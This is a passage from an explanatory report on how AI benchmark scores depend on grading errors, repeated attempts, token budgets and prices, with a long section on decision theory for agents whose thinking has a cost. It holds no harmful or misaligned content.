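An evaluator also can't measure a checker's error rate once and reuse it for every model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Getting more judgements may not help either, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Of about 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one changed the success rate on those problems by at most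 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it raised the success rate by as much as 4.8 points.

### Several submissions in one run

A model can also try again within a single run, with its earlier work still available. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the solve rate rose from a model's first submission to its best result in the run, both with and without oracle feedback.

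| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 14.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 17.3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, models started at about 24% both with and without feedback, and ended at about 50% with it and 33% without it. Feedback also made a statistically significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

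On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough to get 90% of the gain. Humanity's Last Exam, where most answers are short, took 12 or 13, so models may have guessed some answers. A model that learns after each try whether it was right can solve any five-option question within five submissions, which is why McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions. Some of the remaining questions may also have few plausible answers. By contrast, a model is very unlikely to guess FrontierMath answers, which are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions.

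The gains without feedback are also gains in coverage, because the evaluator scores each run by its best submission. A user who has to choose among the submissions may do worse.

If the evaluator counts only the first submission, the gain disappears by definition. Counting only the last submission keeps the gain on SWE-Bench Pro but lowers the score on HealthBench, where models often replaced good answers with worse ones. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that having a language model choose among the submissions can recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

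### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run (serial scaling) or divide them among several independent runs (parallel scaling). According to AISI, a long run gives the agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, while separate runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by reanalysing their recorded runs. They divided a total budget B among k runs of B/k tokens each, and counted a task as solved if any run reached a correct answer within its share.

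| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

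Splitting the token budget across several runs helps only if each run still gets enough tokens to finish. If a task takes 2 million tokens, a budget of 10 million covers five complete attempts, but ten equal runs would all stop halfway. A model can answer an exam question in far fewer tokens, so on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench even a small budget is better split across several runs. The 2.8-point gain on FrontierMath is too small to mean much, since with 12 problems it amounts to about a third of a problem.

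More attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked this on Humanity's Last Exam by having two stronger models regrade a sample. The original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false acceptances could add about 0.5 points over ten submissions and 5 points over a hundred, well short of the 19-point gain.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench is less trustworthy because grading errors probably account for some of it. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38, and the grader's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but pass@10 needs only one success in ten attempts, so an error that raises a poor answer above the threshold can turn a failure into a success, while one that lowers a good answer usually makes no difference.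 If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserved 0.30 would pass 37% of the time, and ten such answers would almost always include a pass. The real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which weakens this effect.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, though the trend is rough, with only six models per benchmark. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer FrontierMath problems with ten short runs than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. A model that usually succeeds at the first attempt has less to gain from another, and newer models also make better use of a long run. An evaluator could therefore underestimate the newest models on long tasks by always splitting the budget ten ways, or most models on short questions by always using a single run.

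### Do these scores measure capability?

The case for counting many attempts is strongest where the user has a reliable checker, such as a program's tests, a proof checker or an exploit that visibly works. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic in such settings. If an intruder can make 100 attempts and needs only one to work, pass@100 is a better measure of the danger than the single-attempt success rate. Coverage also matters, according to Epoch AI, because future models may reliably solve problems that today's models solve only occasionally.

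Scores with oracle feedback overstate how well models would do on open questions, because only someone who already has the answers can give that feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, models had a 24% success rate on the first submission and reached 50% with feedback. For a researcher with a new question of that kind, 24% is the better guide, unless the researcher has some other way to recognise a right answer.

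Even with a perfect checker, attempts may be limited. A website may lock an account after five wrong passwords, and a failed break-in may alert the people defending the network. The evaluator has to choose a number of attempts, k, that fits the situation, and the choice can decide which model looks more capable. Suppose one model solves each of 100 tasks 10% of the time, and another always solves 30 of them and never solves the rest. The second model leads 30% to 10% on a single attempt, but the first leads by over 99% to 30% with 50 attempts. Training can produce such a reversal. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that a model's single-attempt score and its coverage at large k can move in opposite directions, and recommends reporting the whole curve of coverage against k.

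Coverage is most useful as an upper limit, because no method of choosing among the same attempts can select a right answer that the model never produced. Low coverage is therefore good evidence that users with the same tools and no more attempts will fail, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that they will succeed.

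## What does a rational agent do when thinking has a cost?

A rational agent keeps thinking as long as it expects the improvement in its decision to outweigh the time and other resources that more thought would use, and then it acts. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent can work out, without using any resources, which action has the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to account for the resources that thinking uses, which differ in what the agent optimises and in whose resources the optimising uses.

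### Satisficing and type II rationality

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people perform the calculations of standard theory in any complex choice. In his alternative, people divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house, for example, might consider $15,000 acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, but Simon points out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next.

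The boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory is the aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a search usually ends with a satisfactory option. Simon's method can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When Simon looked only for a clearly winning line in two such positions, he needed to check fewer than 100 variations. He later called this approach satisficing. *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, an online essay about simple decision rules, explains the word as a blend of "sufficing" and "satisfying".

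The seller could also calculate the best aspiration level, which Simon shows is, on any day, the price the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and a dealer will pay $12,000 on the last day. On the day before, the seller should accept anything above $12,000, which gives an expected price of $15,200. One day earlier, the seller should hold out for $15,200, and the day before that for about $16,350. But this calculation requires the seller to know the probabilities of all future offers. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

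The statistician I. J. Good called perfect rationality "type I" and defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. Good's agent stops searching when more search isn't worth the resources, whereas Simon's stops when it has found something good enough, and may have no idea what more search would require or bring. Simon thought this ignorance was normal and said it was why his simpler model was useful.

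### The value of a computation

To apply Good's definition, an agent needs a way to value a computation. Economists already had a theory of the value of learning a fact before making a decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the extension of this theory to thinking, where the new information comes from inside the agent. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation in the usual way, as the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent stops when no available computation has a positive value.

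An example adapted from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) shows how the rule works. A player gets $1,000 for winning a game and must choose between two moves. The familiar move wins half the time, so it is worth $500. The unfamiliar move wins either one third or two thirds of the time, and the player thinks the two rates are equally likely. The player can simulate games that start with the unfamiliar move, for $5 each.

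If the first simulation ends in a win, the unfamiliar move's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%, and the player should switch to it. If it ends in a loss, the player stays with the familiar move. The simulation therefore raises the expected prize from $500 to about $528, which is well worth the $5 cost.

After one simulated win, one more simulation looks useless, because a win would only confirm the choice and a loss would put the two moves level again. A player who looks just one step ahead would stop here, with an expected net gain of about $23. But two losses in a row would change the decision, so the best policy is to continue until simulated wins and losses differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average and costs $18, but it raises the expected prize by $50, for a net gain of $32. Hay and colleagues prove that this weakness of the one-step rule is general. A player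 who follows it never continues when the best policy is to stop, but often stops too soon.

They also prove that a rational agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Here, knowing the true odds would add about $83 to the expected prize, so the player should expect to run no more than 17 simulations.

The limit applies only to the average. Two simulations cancel each other out four times in nine, which leaves the player no better informed than before. About once in 660 games, this happens eight times in a row. The player then runs at least 18 simulations, which cost at least $90, more than perfect knowledge would have been worth. Continuing is still rational because the money already spent is gone either way and the next simulations are worth their price.

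With other starting beliefs, the number of simulations has a firm limit. If the player starts out treating every winning chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, each new result moves the estimate less than the one before. In that case, with the same costs, the best policy never uses more than 47 simulations.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian object that Good's definition leaves out the computation needed to choose how to deliberate. As they read it, a type II agent picks the best possible deliberation for each decision, and making that choice can be harder than solving the original problem. A chess program might have to examine far more lines of play than it has time for just to find the most useful ones to examine.

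Their alternative, bounded optimality, concerns the whole program. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments, each with a probability. If V(l, M, E) is the expected performance of program l on machine M in those environments, a bounded-optimal agent runs

the program l in L that makes V(l, M, E) as large as possible.

Everything the program does takes time on the machine, including any reasoning about what to reason about. A real machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must achieve the maximum expected performance. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a computer with eight megabytes of memory. At least one of the programs that fit must have the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

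The best program depends on how time matters. One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their addresses. Suppose a quick method takes 2 seconds and earns an average of 50 cents per letter, while a slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 70 cents. If the next letter always arrives after 5 seconds, only the quick method finishes in time. If it arrives after 10, both finish and the slow one earns more. If there is no deadline but each second costs money, the slow method is better when a second costs less than 4 cents, because it earns 20 cents more for 5 extra seconds of work.

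Russell and Subramanian prove that with a fixed deadline or a fixed penalty for each second used, the best program of this kind runs a single method. When the deadline is uncertain, running a quick method first and then a slower one may be better, because some answer is then ready if time runs out.

### Applying the idea to people

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) uses a similar idea to explain human thinking. A researcher using this method describes the problem a person faces, makes assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much time and other resources they use, and works out the best strategy under those assumptions. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two differ.

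Behaviour that looks irrational may be a sensible way to economise. Suppose a person must guess which of two claims is true and can read reports that are each right 70% of the time. If reading a report costs 1% of the prize for a correct guess, someone who decides in advance how many to read should read eleven and go with the majority. Two more reports would raise the chance of a correct guess by only 1.6 percentage points, at a cost of 2% of the prize. An observer who saw this person ignore all later reports, whichever claim they supported, might call it a bias towards first impressions.

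The main differences between these approaches are as follows:

| Approach | What is optimised | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Nothing in general; the agent takes the first option that meets its aspiration level | The agent, which need not know the cost |
| Type II rationality | The deliberation behind a single decision | The agent pays for deliberating, but not for selecting the deliberation |
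| Bounded optimality | The whole program, for a given machine and set of environments | The agent pays for everything the program does; the designer pays for finding it |
| Resource-rational analysis | A person's mental strategy, given the brain's limits | The person pays for using the strategy; learning and evolution presumably find it |

### Machine games

When several agents interact, the cost of thinking can also change how each responds to the others. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, distinguish two traditions in game theory. The first, begun by Abraham Neyman, limits how much computation a player can do. In the second, begun by Ariel Rubinstein, computation instead reduces the player's payoff. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, develop the second approach into a general theory of "machine games".

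In a machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program, instead of choosing an action directly. The game proceeds as follows:

1. Each player i has some private information tᵢ, called the player's type.
2. The chosen machine Mᵢ reads tᵢ, may toss coins, and outputs an action aᵢ.
3. A complexity function assigns the run a number cᵢ, which can stand for running time, memory, the length of the program or the difficulty of finding it.
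4. Player i receives the utility uᵢ(t, a, c), which depends on everyone's types, actions and complexities.

In the simplest case, a player's utility is the payoff from the action minus a penalty for the player's own computation. But utility can also depend on the complexity of the other players' computations, so a player might care only about being faster than a rival.

Halpern and Pass introduce the theory with a game for one player. The player receives a random odd number that is n binary digits long and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is.

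Now suppose that an exact test costs k dollars. It earns 2 − k, which is more than the $1 for declining only if k is below 1. The player could also give an answer that is right with probability q, after spending k on it. This is better than declining if

2q − 1,000(1 − q) − k > 1, that is, if q > (1,001 + k) / 1,002.

Even a free guess therefore has to be right more than 99.9% of the time. Only about 0.29% of odd numbers with 1,000 binary digits (about 300 decimal digits) are prime, so a player who always answered "not prime" would be right 99.71% of the time and still lose about 89 cents per game on average. If an exact test costs $5, the player should decline.

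Halpern and Pass expect most people to decline once the number is long enough. But primes become rarer as numbers get longer. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than one odd number in 1,002 is prime, so under their payoffs, always answering "not prime" earns more than declining and requires no computation.

### Adding a cheap test

Suppose that the player with the 1,000-digit binary number can also use a randomised test. The widely used Miller–Rabin test checks the number in rounds. A prime passes every round, while a number that isn't prime passes any one round with a probability of at most one quarter. If the rounds use independent random choices, a non-prime passes r rounds with a probability of at most 1/4ʳ. Let each round cost 1 cent, and let the player answer "prime" only if the number passes them all. Even if the number is always one of the hardest non-primes, the player earns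 at least

2 − 1,002/4ʳ − 0.01r dollars on average.

| Rounds | Largest chance of a wrong answer | Lowest expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −$248.51 |
| 5 | 0.098% | $0.97 |
| 6 | 0.024% | $1.70 |
| 8 | 0.0015% | $1.905 |
| 9 | 0.0004% | $1.906 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | $1.899 |
| 20 | Under one in a trillion | $1.80 |

If rounds were free, five would make the player just accurate enough to answer, but they cost 5 cents, so declining is slightly better. With six rounds the player should answer, and nine rounds are best. A tenth would cost one cent and reduce expected losses by only about 0.3 cents.

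The player now answers every question instead of none, although the payoffs and the player's dislike of losing $1,000 are the same as before. Only the set of available machines has changed, so a refusal to answer, in this game or in a test, can be due to how much computation the available methods require.

Halpern and Pass normally have the player choose a machine before seeing the number, so that one machine has to deal with every number that might come up. If the player could choose after learning everything about the number, the game would be easy, because the player could pick a trivial program that always prints "prime" or one that always prints "not prime", and it would give the right answer immediately.

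A player can also be unsure about mathematics. Whether a number is prime is not a matter of chance, and an ideal reasoner would give the wrong answer zero probability. In the earlier paper *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) let a player be unsure whether a machine's answer is right and how long the machine will take.

### Games without an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every game with finitely many players and actions has one, provided that players can randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each option with probability one third.

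Halpern and Pass show that an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if randomising reduces a player's payoff. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and that 1 is deducted from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same choice, or 2 for using one that randomises. If both players randomise evenly, each expects 0 − 2 = −2. Either could get 0 − 1 = −1 by always playing rock, which still breaks even against a random opponent. More generally, against any given opponent, some fixed choice does at least as well as randomising before the deduction, and its deduction is smaller, so neither player can be randomising in an equilibrium. Two fixed choices can't form an equilibrium either. If one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper, and then the first should switch to scissors, and so on.

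An equilibrium can be missing even if a player may toss thousands of coins for free. After T tosses, the probability of every outcome is a whole number divided by 2ᵀ, which can never equal the one third needed for each of rock, paper and scissors. This failure matters much less in practice. A player can toss a coin twice, assign three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and repeat both tosses if the fourth comes up. With 10,000 free tosses, the remaining imbalance is far too small for anyone to exploit, so there is an approximate equilibrium. Halpern and Pass also prove that an exact one exists if randomising is free and the players choose among finitely many deterministic machines, with finitely many possible types.

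The cost of thinking can also create equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, standard theory predicts that they will defect in every round. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

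Halpern and Pass consider a player who uses tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. The best reply is to do the same but defect in the last round, which gains 2 points in their version of the game. But this requires memory to count the rounds. If each round is worth 90% as much as the one before, the gain from defecting in the fiftieth round shrinks to about 0.01 points. If players lose more points than that for using the extra memory, tit for tat is an equilibrium and they cooperate throughout.

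This explanation is attractive because people often cooperate in such games. Halpern and Pass concede that the theory could explain almost any behaviour, since a high enough cost for switching makes any computable strategy look rational. The same objection applies to resource-rational analysis if researchers choose the costs after seeing the behaviour. Researchers can address this by varying the cost. Halpern and Pass suggest giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If players then start to defect near the end, the effort of counting probably mattered.

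### The regress problem

Choosing how to think also takes thought. Before running a primality test, the player might compare several tests, and before that might consider whether comparing them is worthwhile. If every choice requires an earlier choice about how to make it, the agent never begins.

Halpern and Pass avoid this regress in machine games by assuming that working out which machine is best doesn't reduce a player's utility, and that players know how much using each machine would reduce it. They acknowledge that even estimating the probability that a machine will stop within 10,000 steps takes computation.

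They defend the assumption for players with enough experience to know how the machines behave. This seems reasonable for a familiar task. In the primality game, using the randomised test earns about 91 cents more than declining. A player who expects to play once shouldn't spend more than that on learning about the test, but one who expects to play 1,000 times could spend about $900. The regress is therefore most serious for decisions that come up only once.

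Their 2011 paper shows how to value such knowledge. Suppose a safe has a combination of 40 binary digits and holds a number worth a million dollars to whoever learns it. The first 20 digits of the combination reveal nothing about that number, so the usual calculation values them at zero. But knowing them cuts the possible combinations from about a trillion to about a million. If a player has time to try only about a million, the expected gain rises from about $1 to the full million. The same calculation can value the discovery of a better algorithm.

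Halpern and Pass also sketch a version in which the player starts with a few machines it understands. One of them "thinks", which may produce new machines or better estimates of the existing ones. The player can stop thinking at any time and use the best machine it knows. This describes real problem solving more accurately, but the player still needs a way to judge whether more thinking is likely to help.

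Bounded optimality instead deals with the regress by having the designer choose the agent's program. The agent only runs that program, which may be a fixed rule with no reasoning about reasoning. The designer still has to find the program, and Russell and Subramanian could do so only for simple cases such as the mail sorter.

Most practical methods only approximate the best choice of computations. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* acknowledges that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but argues that a little reasoning about what to compute can work better than either no such reasoning or an attempt to find the best sequence. Hay and colleagues support this with experiments in the board game Go, where their approximate rules for choosing which moves to simulate outperformed a standard method that doesn't estimate the value of a computation. An agent can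 also use many earlier problems to learn when another step tends to help, as the title of *Learning to select computations* suggests.

Choosing still takes effort under all of these replies, but they show that an agent can act without finishing the regress. It can start from a habit or a rule of thumb that took no effort to choose, and improve it when the stakes justify more thought.

### When simple rules do better

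Supporters of ecological rationality, most prominently the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than an elaborate calculation, even when the calculation takes no effort, whereas in the theories described so far, thinking less saves effort but reduces accuracy. They judge a rule by how well it fits the environment in which people use it. With take-the-best, one of their best-known rules, a person compares two options using only the most reliable clue that distinguishes them.

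Ignoring information can help because a complex method has more to estimate, and with little data its estimates are poor. Suppose a company wants to predict daily sales in each of ten similar shops. The standard deviation of the shops' true averages is about 1 unit, while that of daily sales within a single shop is about 5. With four days of data, using each shop's own average gives an expected squared error of 6.25. Using one average for all ten shops gives about 1.5, even though it ignores the differences between them. With 100 days of data, the separate averages are more accurate, with an error of 0.25 compared with about 0.9 for the single average.

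An agent that already knew how much the shops differ could combine the two averages and do better than with either alone, so this isn't quite a case of extra computation doing harm. As with the unused browser in the earlier argument about lower bounds, an agent with correct beliefs that can ignore an extra calculation without loss cannot expect to do worse by having it. The simple rule does better when the agent trusts the complex one too much, or doesn't know enough about its environment to correct it. Supporters of ecological rationality reply that this is normal outside games and laboratories, where people rarely know the relevant probabilities.

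Bounded optimality can accommodate much of this, because a simple rule is also a program, and it is bounded-optimal if it performs best in the environment. But to identify the bounded-optimal program, the designer has to know which environments the agent will face and how likely each one is. Simon made a similar point about the house seller, who could calculate the perfect acceptance price only by knowing in advance how likely every future offer was.

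## What can a test score show when computation is costly?

If an agent stops thinking when further thought isn't worth the expense, its score depends on its ability, the price of computation and the value of success. A single score can't separate these influences. An evaluator can learn more by changing the price, the reward or the budget and seeing whether the score changes.

### When inability and unwillingness give the same score

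Suppose a test has 100 problems. The first takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the second 2,000, and so on up to 100,000, and each right answer earns $1. A capable agent could solve them all, but it pays 2.5 cents per thousand tokens and skips any problem that would cost more than it earns, so it solves only the first 40. A limited agent pays almost nothing for tokens but can't reason coherently for more than 40,000 of them, so it solves the same 40 problems.

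If the evaluator raises the reward to $2, the capable agent solves 80 problems and the limited agent still solves 40. Halving the price of tokens has the same effect, because the capable agent only compares cost with reward. A refusal to answer is just as ambiguous. In the earlier game, a player declined to say whether a number was prime because testing it took too much computation.

Economists know this problem from the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. The theory, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, assumes that all information is available but takes effort to process, so people choose what to attend to and how closely. In the usual version, the cost is proportional to how much the person's uncertainty falls. Suppose someone chooses between two options that look equally good beforehand, and the right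 one is worth v more than the wrong one. If a unit of information costs c, the best strategy picks the right option with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−v/c)).

Accuracy is 88% with v = $2 and c = $1, and also with v = $1 and c = 50 cents. Even an observer who accepts the theory can therefore learn only the ratio of stakes to cost from this accuracy. Someone who doesn't weigh costs and is right 88% of the time would look the same. Doubling the stakes would distinguish the two, because the accuracy of the person who weighs costs would rise to 98%.

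Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, points out that ordinary choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which patterns of mistakes could come from a sensible trade-off between the cost of information and its benefits, and how far an observer can infer that cost. But according to *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023), researchers who apply the theory have to make hard-to-verify assumptions about people's ability to acquire information.

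An agent's inefficiency can fairly count against its ability, since someone who needs a week for an hour's work is less able to do it. But the price of a token and the reward for an answer shouldn't count, because they can change overnight without any change in the agent.

*Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 447 students in the United States and 280 in Shanghai were given 25 mathematics questions from PISA, an international comparison of 15-year-olds. Just before the test, about half the students, chosen at random, received $25 or the equivalent and learned that they would lose $1 for each question they did not answer correctly. They had no time to study, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test. In the United States, the paid students answered about 1.5 more questions correctly than the unpaid students, partly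 because they attempted more, while the payment had no significant effect in Shanghai.

Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same extra effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th place in the 2012 PISA mathematics ranking. This is a large extrapolation from two American schools, and Andreas Schleicher, a PISA official, told The Hechinger Report that the lack of payment does not distort the international comparison. Effort explains little of the variation among the American students, whose average score without payment ranged from 6.1 in the weakest group to 19.3 in the strongest. The Shanghai result may mean that those students were already doing their best, or that $25 was too little to matter to them.

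### How a price cut can raise a score

Suppose a model's score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in tokens, a pattern close to the one AISI measured on hacking tasks. With x million tokens, the score is a + b·log₁₀(x). Let λ be the price of a million tokens expressed in points, meaning the number of points that are worth as much to the user as the money. The user's net benefit is then

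a + b·log₁₀(x) − λx.

At the margin, another million tokens adds b/(x ln 10) points and costs λ points. The user should buy tokens until the two are equal, which gives

x* = b / (λ ln 10).

If the price falls to a tenth, x* becomes ten times as large, and the score rises by exactly b.

Suppose a model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and gains 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Tokens cost $10 per million and the user values each point at $5, so λ is 2. The user should buy 2.6 million tokens, for a score of 35%. If the price drops to $1 per million, the user should buy 26 million, for a score of 47%. The total cost is about $26 in both cases. Someone who saw only this user's scores might wrongly attribute the 12-point gain to a better model.

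A tenfold increase in the value of success raises the score as much as a tenfold price cut. An attacker who values each point at $50 would therefore buy ten times as many tokens as this user at either price. Ordinary customers' spending is thus a poor guide to an attacker's.

The result holds only if the curve keeps the same shape as token use increases. If the model stopped improving at 10 million tokens, the user would stop there after the price cut, and the score would rise by 7 points instead of 12.

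Token prices can change quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per token of reasoning models went from 83 times that of other models to about half of it within two quarters, largely because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. This compares different models, so it doesn't show how much cheaper any one of them became. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) also cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that in about a third of 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed token price actually cost more, since some models use many more tokens than others. An evaluator who wants to study the effect of price should record what each run actually cost.

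### How the expected budget changes a run

An agent may work differently if it expects to have more time. Suppose an agent can either process 5 records an hour by hand or spend 4 hours writing a program that processes 20 an hour. If it knows it has 2 hours, it should work by hand and will finish 10 records. If it knows it has 10 hours, it should write the program and will finish 120. But if an evaluator stops the 10-hour run after 2 hours, the agent will have finished none, and that score badly understates what it could have done with a 2-hour limit.

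The scoring rule can matter in the same way. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of 40 others. If each right answer earns a point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the agent should answer everything and will score 66 on average. If each wrong answer loses a point, it will average only 32 by answering everything, but 48 by skipping the 40 hard questions. An agent that doesn't know about the penalty would therefore score 16 points lower for a reason unrelated to how well it can answer the questions. METR therefore recommends telling both people and agents their budget and scoring rule.

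Researchers often apply a limit on computation after models have already answered. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) took answers that six models had written without a fixed limit and rescored them as if the models had been cut off at limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy fell substantially under tight limits, and generally fell less for models that wrote concisely. These scores measure how soon the models normally reach an answer. The models might have done better under a tight limit if they had known about it in advance.

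In *Mind the Cap*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested how telling a model its token budget affects its score. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, mathematics problems in German and Thai. The real limit was always 2,048 tokens, but they told the model it was 128, 256 or 2,048. When the model worked on the Thai problems in Thai, it scored 63.2% when told the limit was 128 and 58.1% when told it was 2,048. This was the only significant difference in four comparisons, and when the model worked in German, it scored lower with the smaller announced limit. Telling a model its limit can evidently change its behaviour, but this experiment gives little basis for predicting how.

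Asking a model for an answer when its tokens run out can matter much more. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) tested this with another small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Whenever the model reached 4,000 tokens without an answer, the researchers ended its reasoning and asked for a short answer. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on competition mathematics and by 56.2 points on graduate-level science questions. The science questions have four options each, so guessing could account for up to about 24 of the 56 points, but the model had probably worked out many of the other answers and kept reasoning instead of giving them.

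A token limit used in training can still affect a model's scores when it is later tested with a higher limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with at most 4,000 tokens per attempt and no reward for attempts that ran out of tokens before giving an answer. On competition problems, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. With the larger limit, the trained model wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, while the original wrote about 27,000. Similar reversals appeared in all 18 of their main training runs, which covered three small models.

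When the researchers removed the trained model's answer, added the word "Wait" and made it continue, its accuracy on the competition problems with 64,000 tokens did not improve, so the model had not merely learned to stop early. A larger budget during evaluation therefore may not undo the effect of a training limit. The effect was greater when attempts hit the limit more often during training. After training with an 8,000-token limit, the model was 22.3 points behind the original at 64,000 tokens if it had trained on hard problems, and 6.8 points behind if it had trained on easier ones.

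### Why unlimited computation is a poor standard

A claim about what a model can do with unlimited computation rules out very little. Even UNIFORM, the random model described earlier, would eventually succeed wherever a program can recognise a right answer. METR quotes *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, on AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. AlphaCode's accuracy rose from close to 0% with one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Kapoor and colleagues saw no limit to how far more computation could raise accuracy.

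Some limits would remain even with unlimited computation. More reasoning cannot reveal the contents of a file the system has never seen, and a system with no way to recognise a right answer may produce one but fail to identify it. But evaluators can rarely tell from a flat curve that they have found such a limit. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from a cap on the number of turns or from a time limit.

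A capability claim is more informative if it includes a cost. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose dividing the expected cost of one attempt, C, by its probability of success, R:

cost-of-pass = C / R.

Cost-of-pass is the average cost of getting one right answer when a system makes independent attempts until one succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at 10 cents each has a cost-of-pass of $100. UNIFORM's cost-of-pass for a particular ten-token answer is 10⁴¹ dollars, even at a billionth of a dollar per attempt, so only the first model could succeed in practice.

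### Comparing two models whose curves cross

Tom Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, which METR published in July 2026, surveys ways to compare agents whose scores depend on spending. The choice of method matters most when one model is better at low spending and the other at high spending, as with the original and trained models in *Budget Internalization*. The table gives an invented example with two models and a human expert. Between the rows, scores rise steadily with the logarithm of spending, and neither model improves beyond $10,000.

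| Spending per task | Model A | Model B | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| $10 | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| $100 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 90% | 100% |

Three of the metrics in METR's note can be read almost directly from these curves: the score at a fixed expenditure, the score at the plateau, and the expenditure needed for a fixed score. The expenditure-adjusted score is the score when the user spends the best amount, minus that amount converted into points. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. The next table applies these metrics and cost-of-pass to the two models, treating each score as the probability that an attempt succeeds.

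| Metric | Setting | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed expenditure | $10 | 50% | 30% | A |
| | $1,000 | 60% | 70% | B |
| Score at plateau | | 60% | 90% | B |
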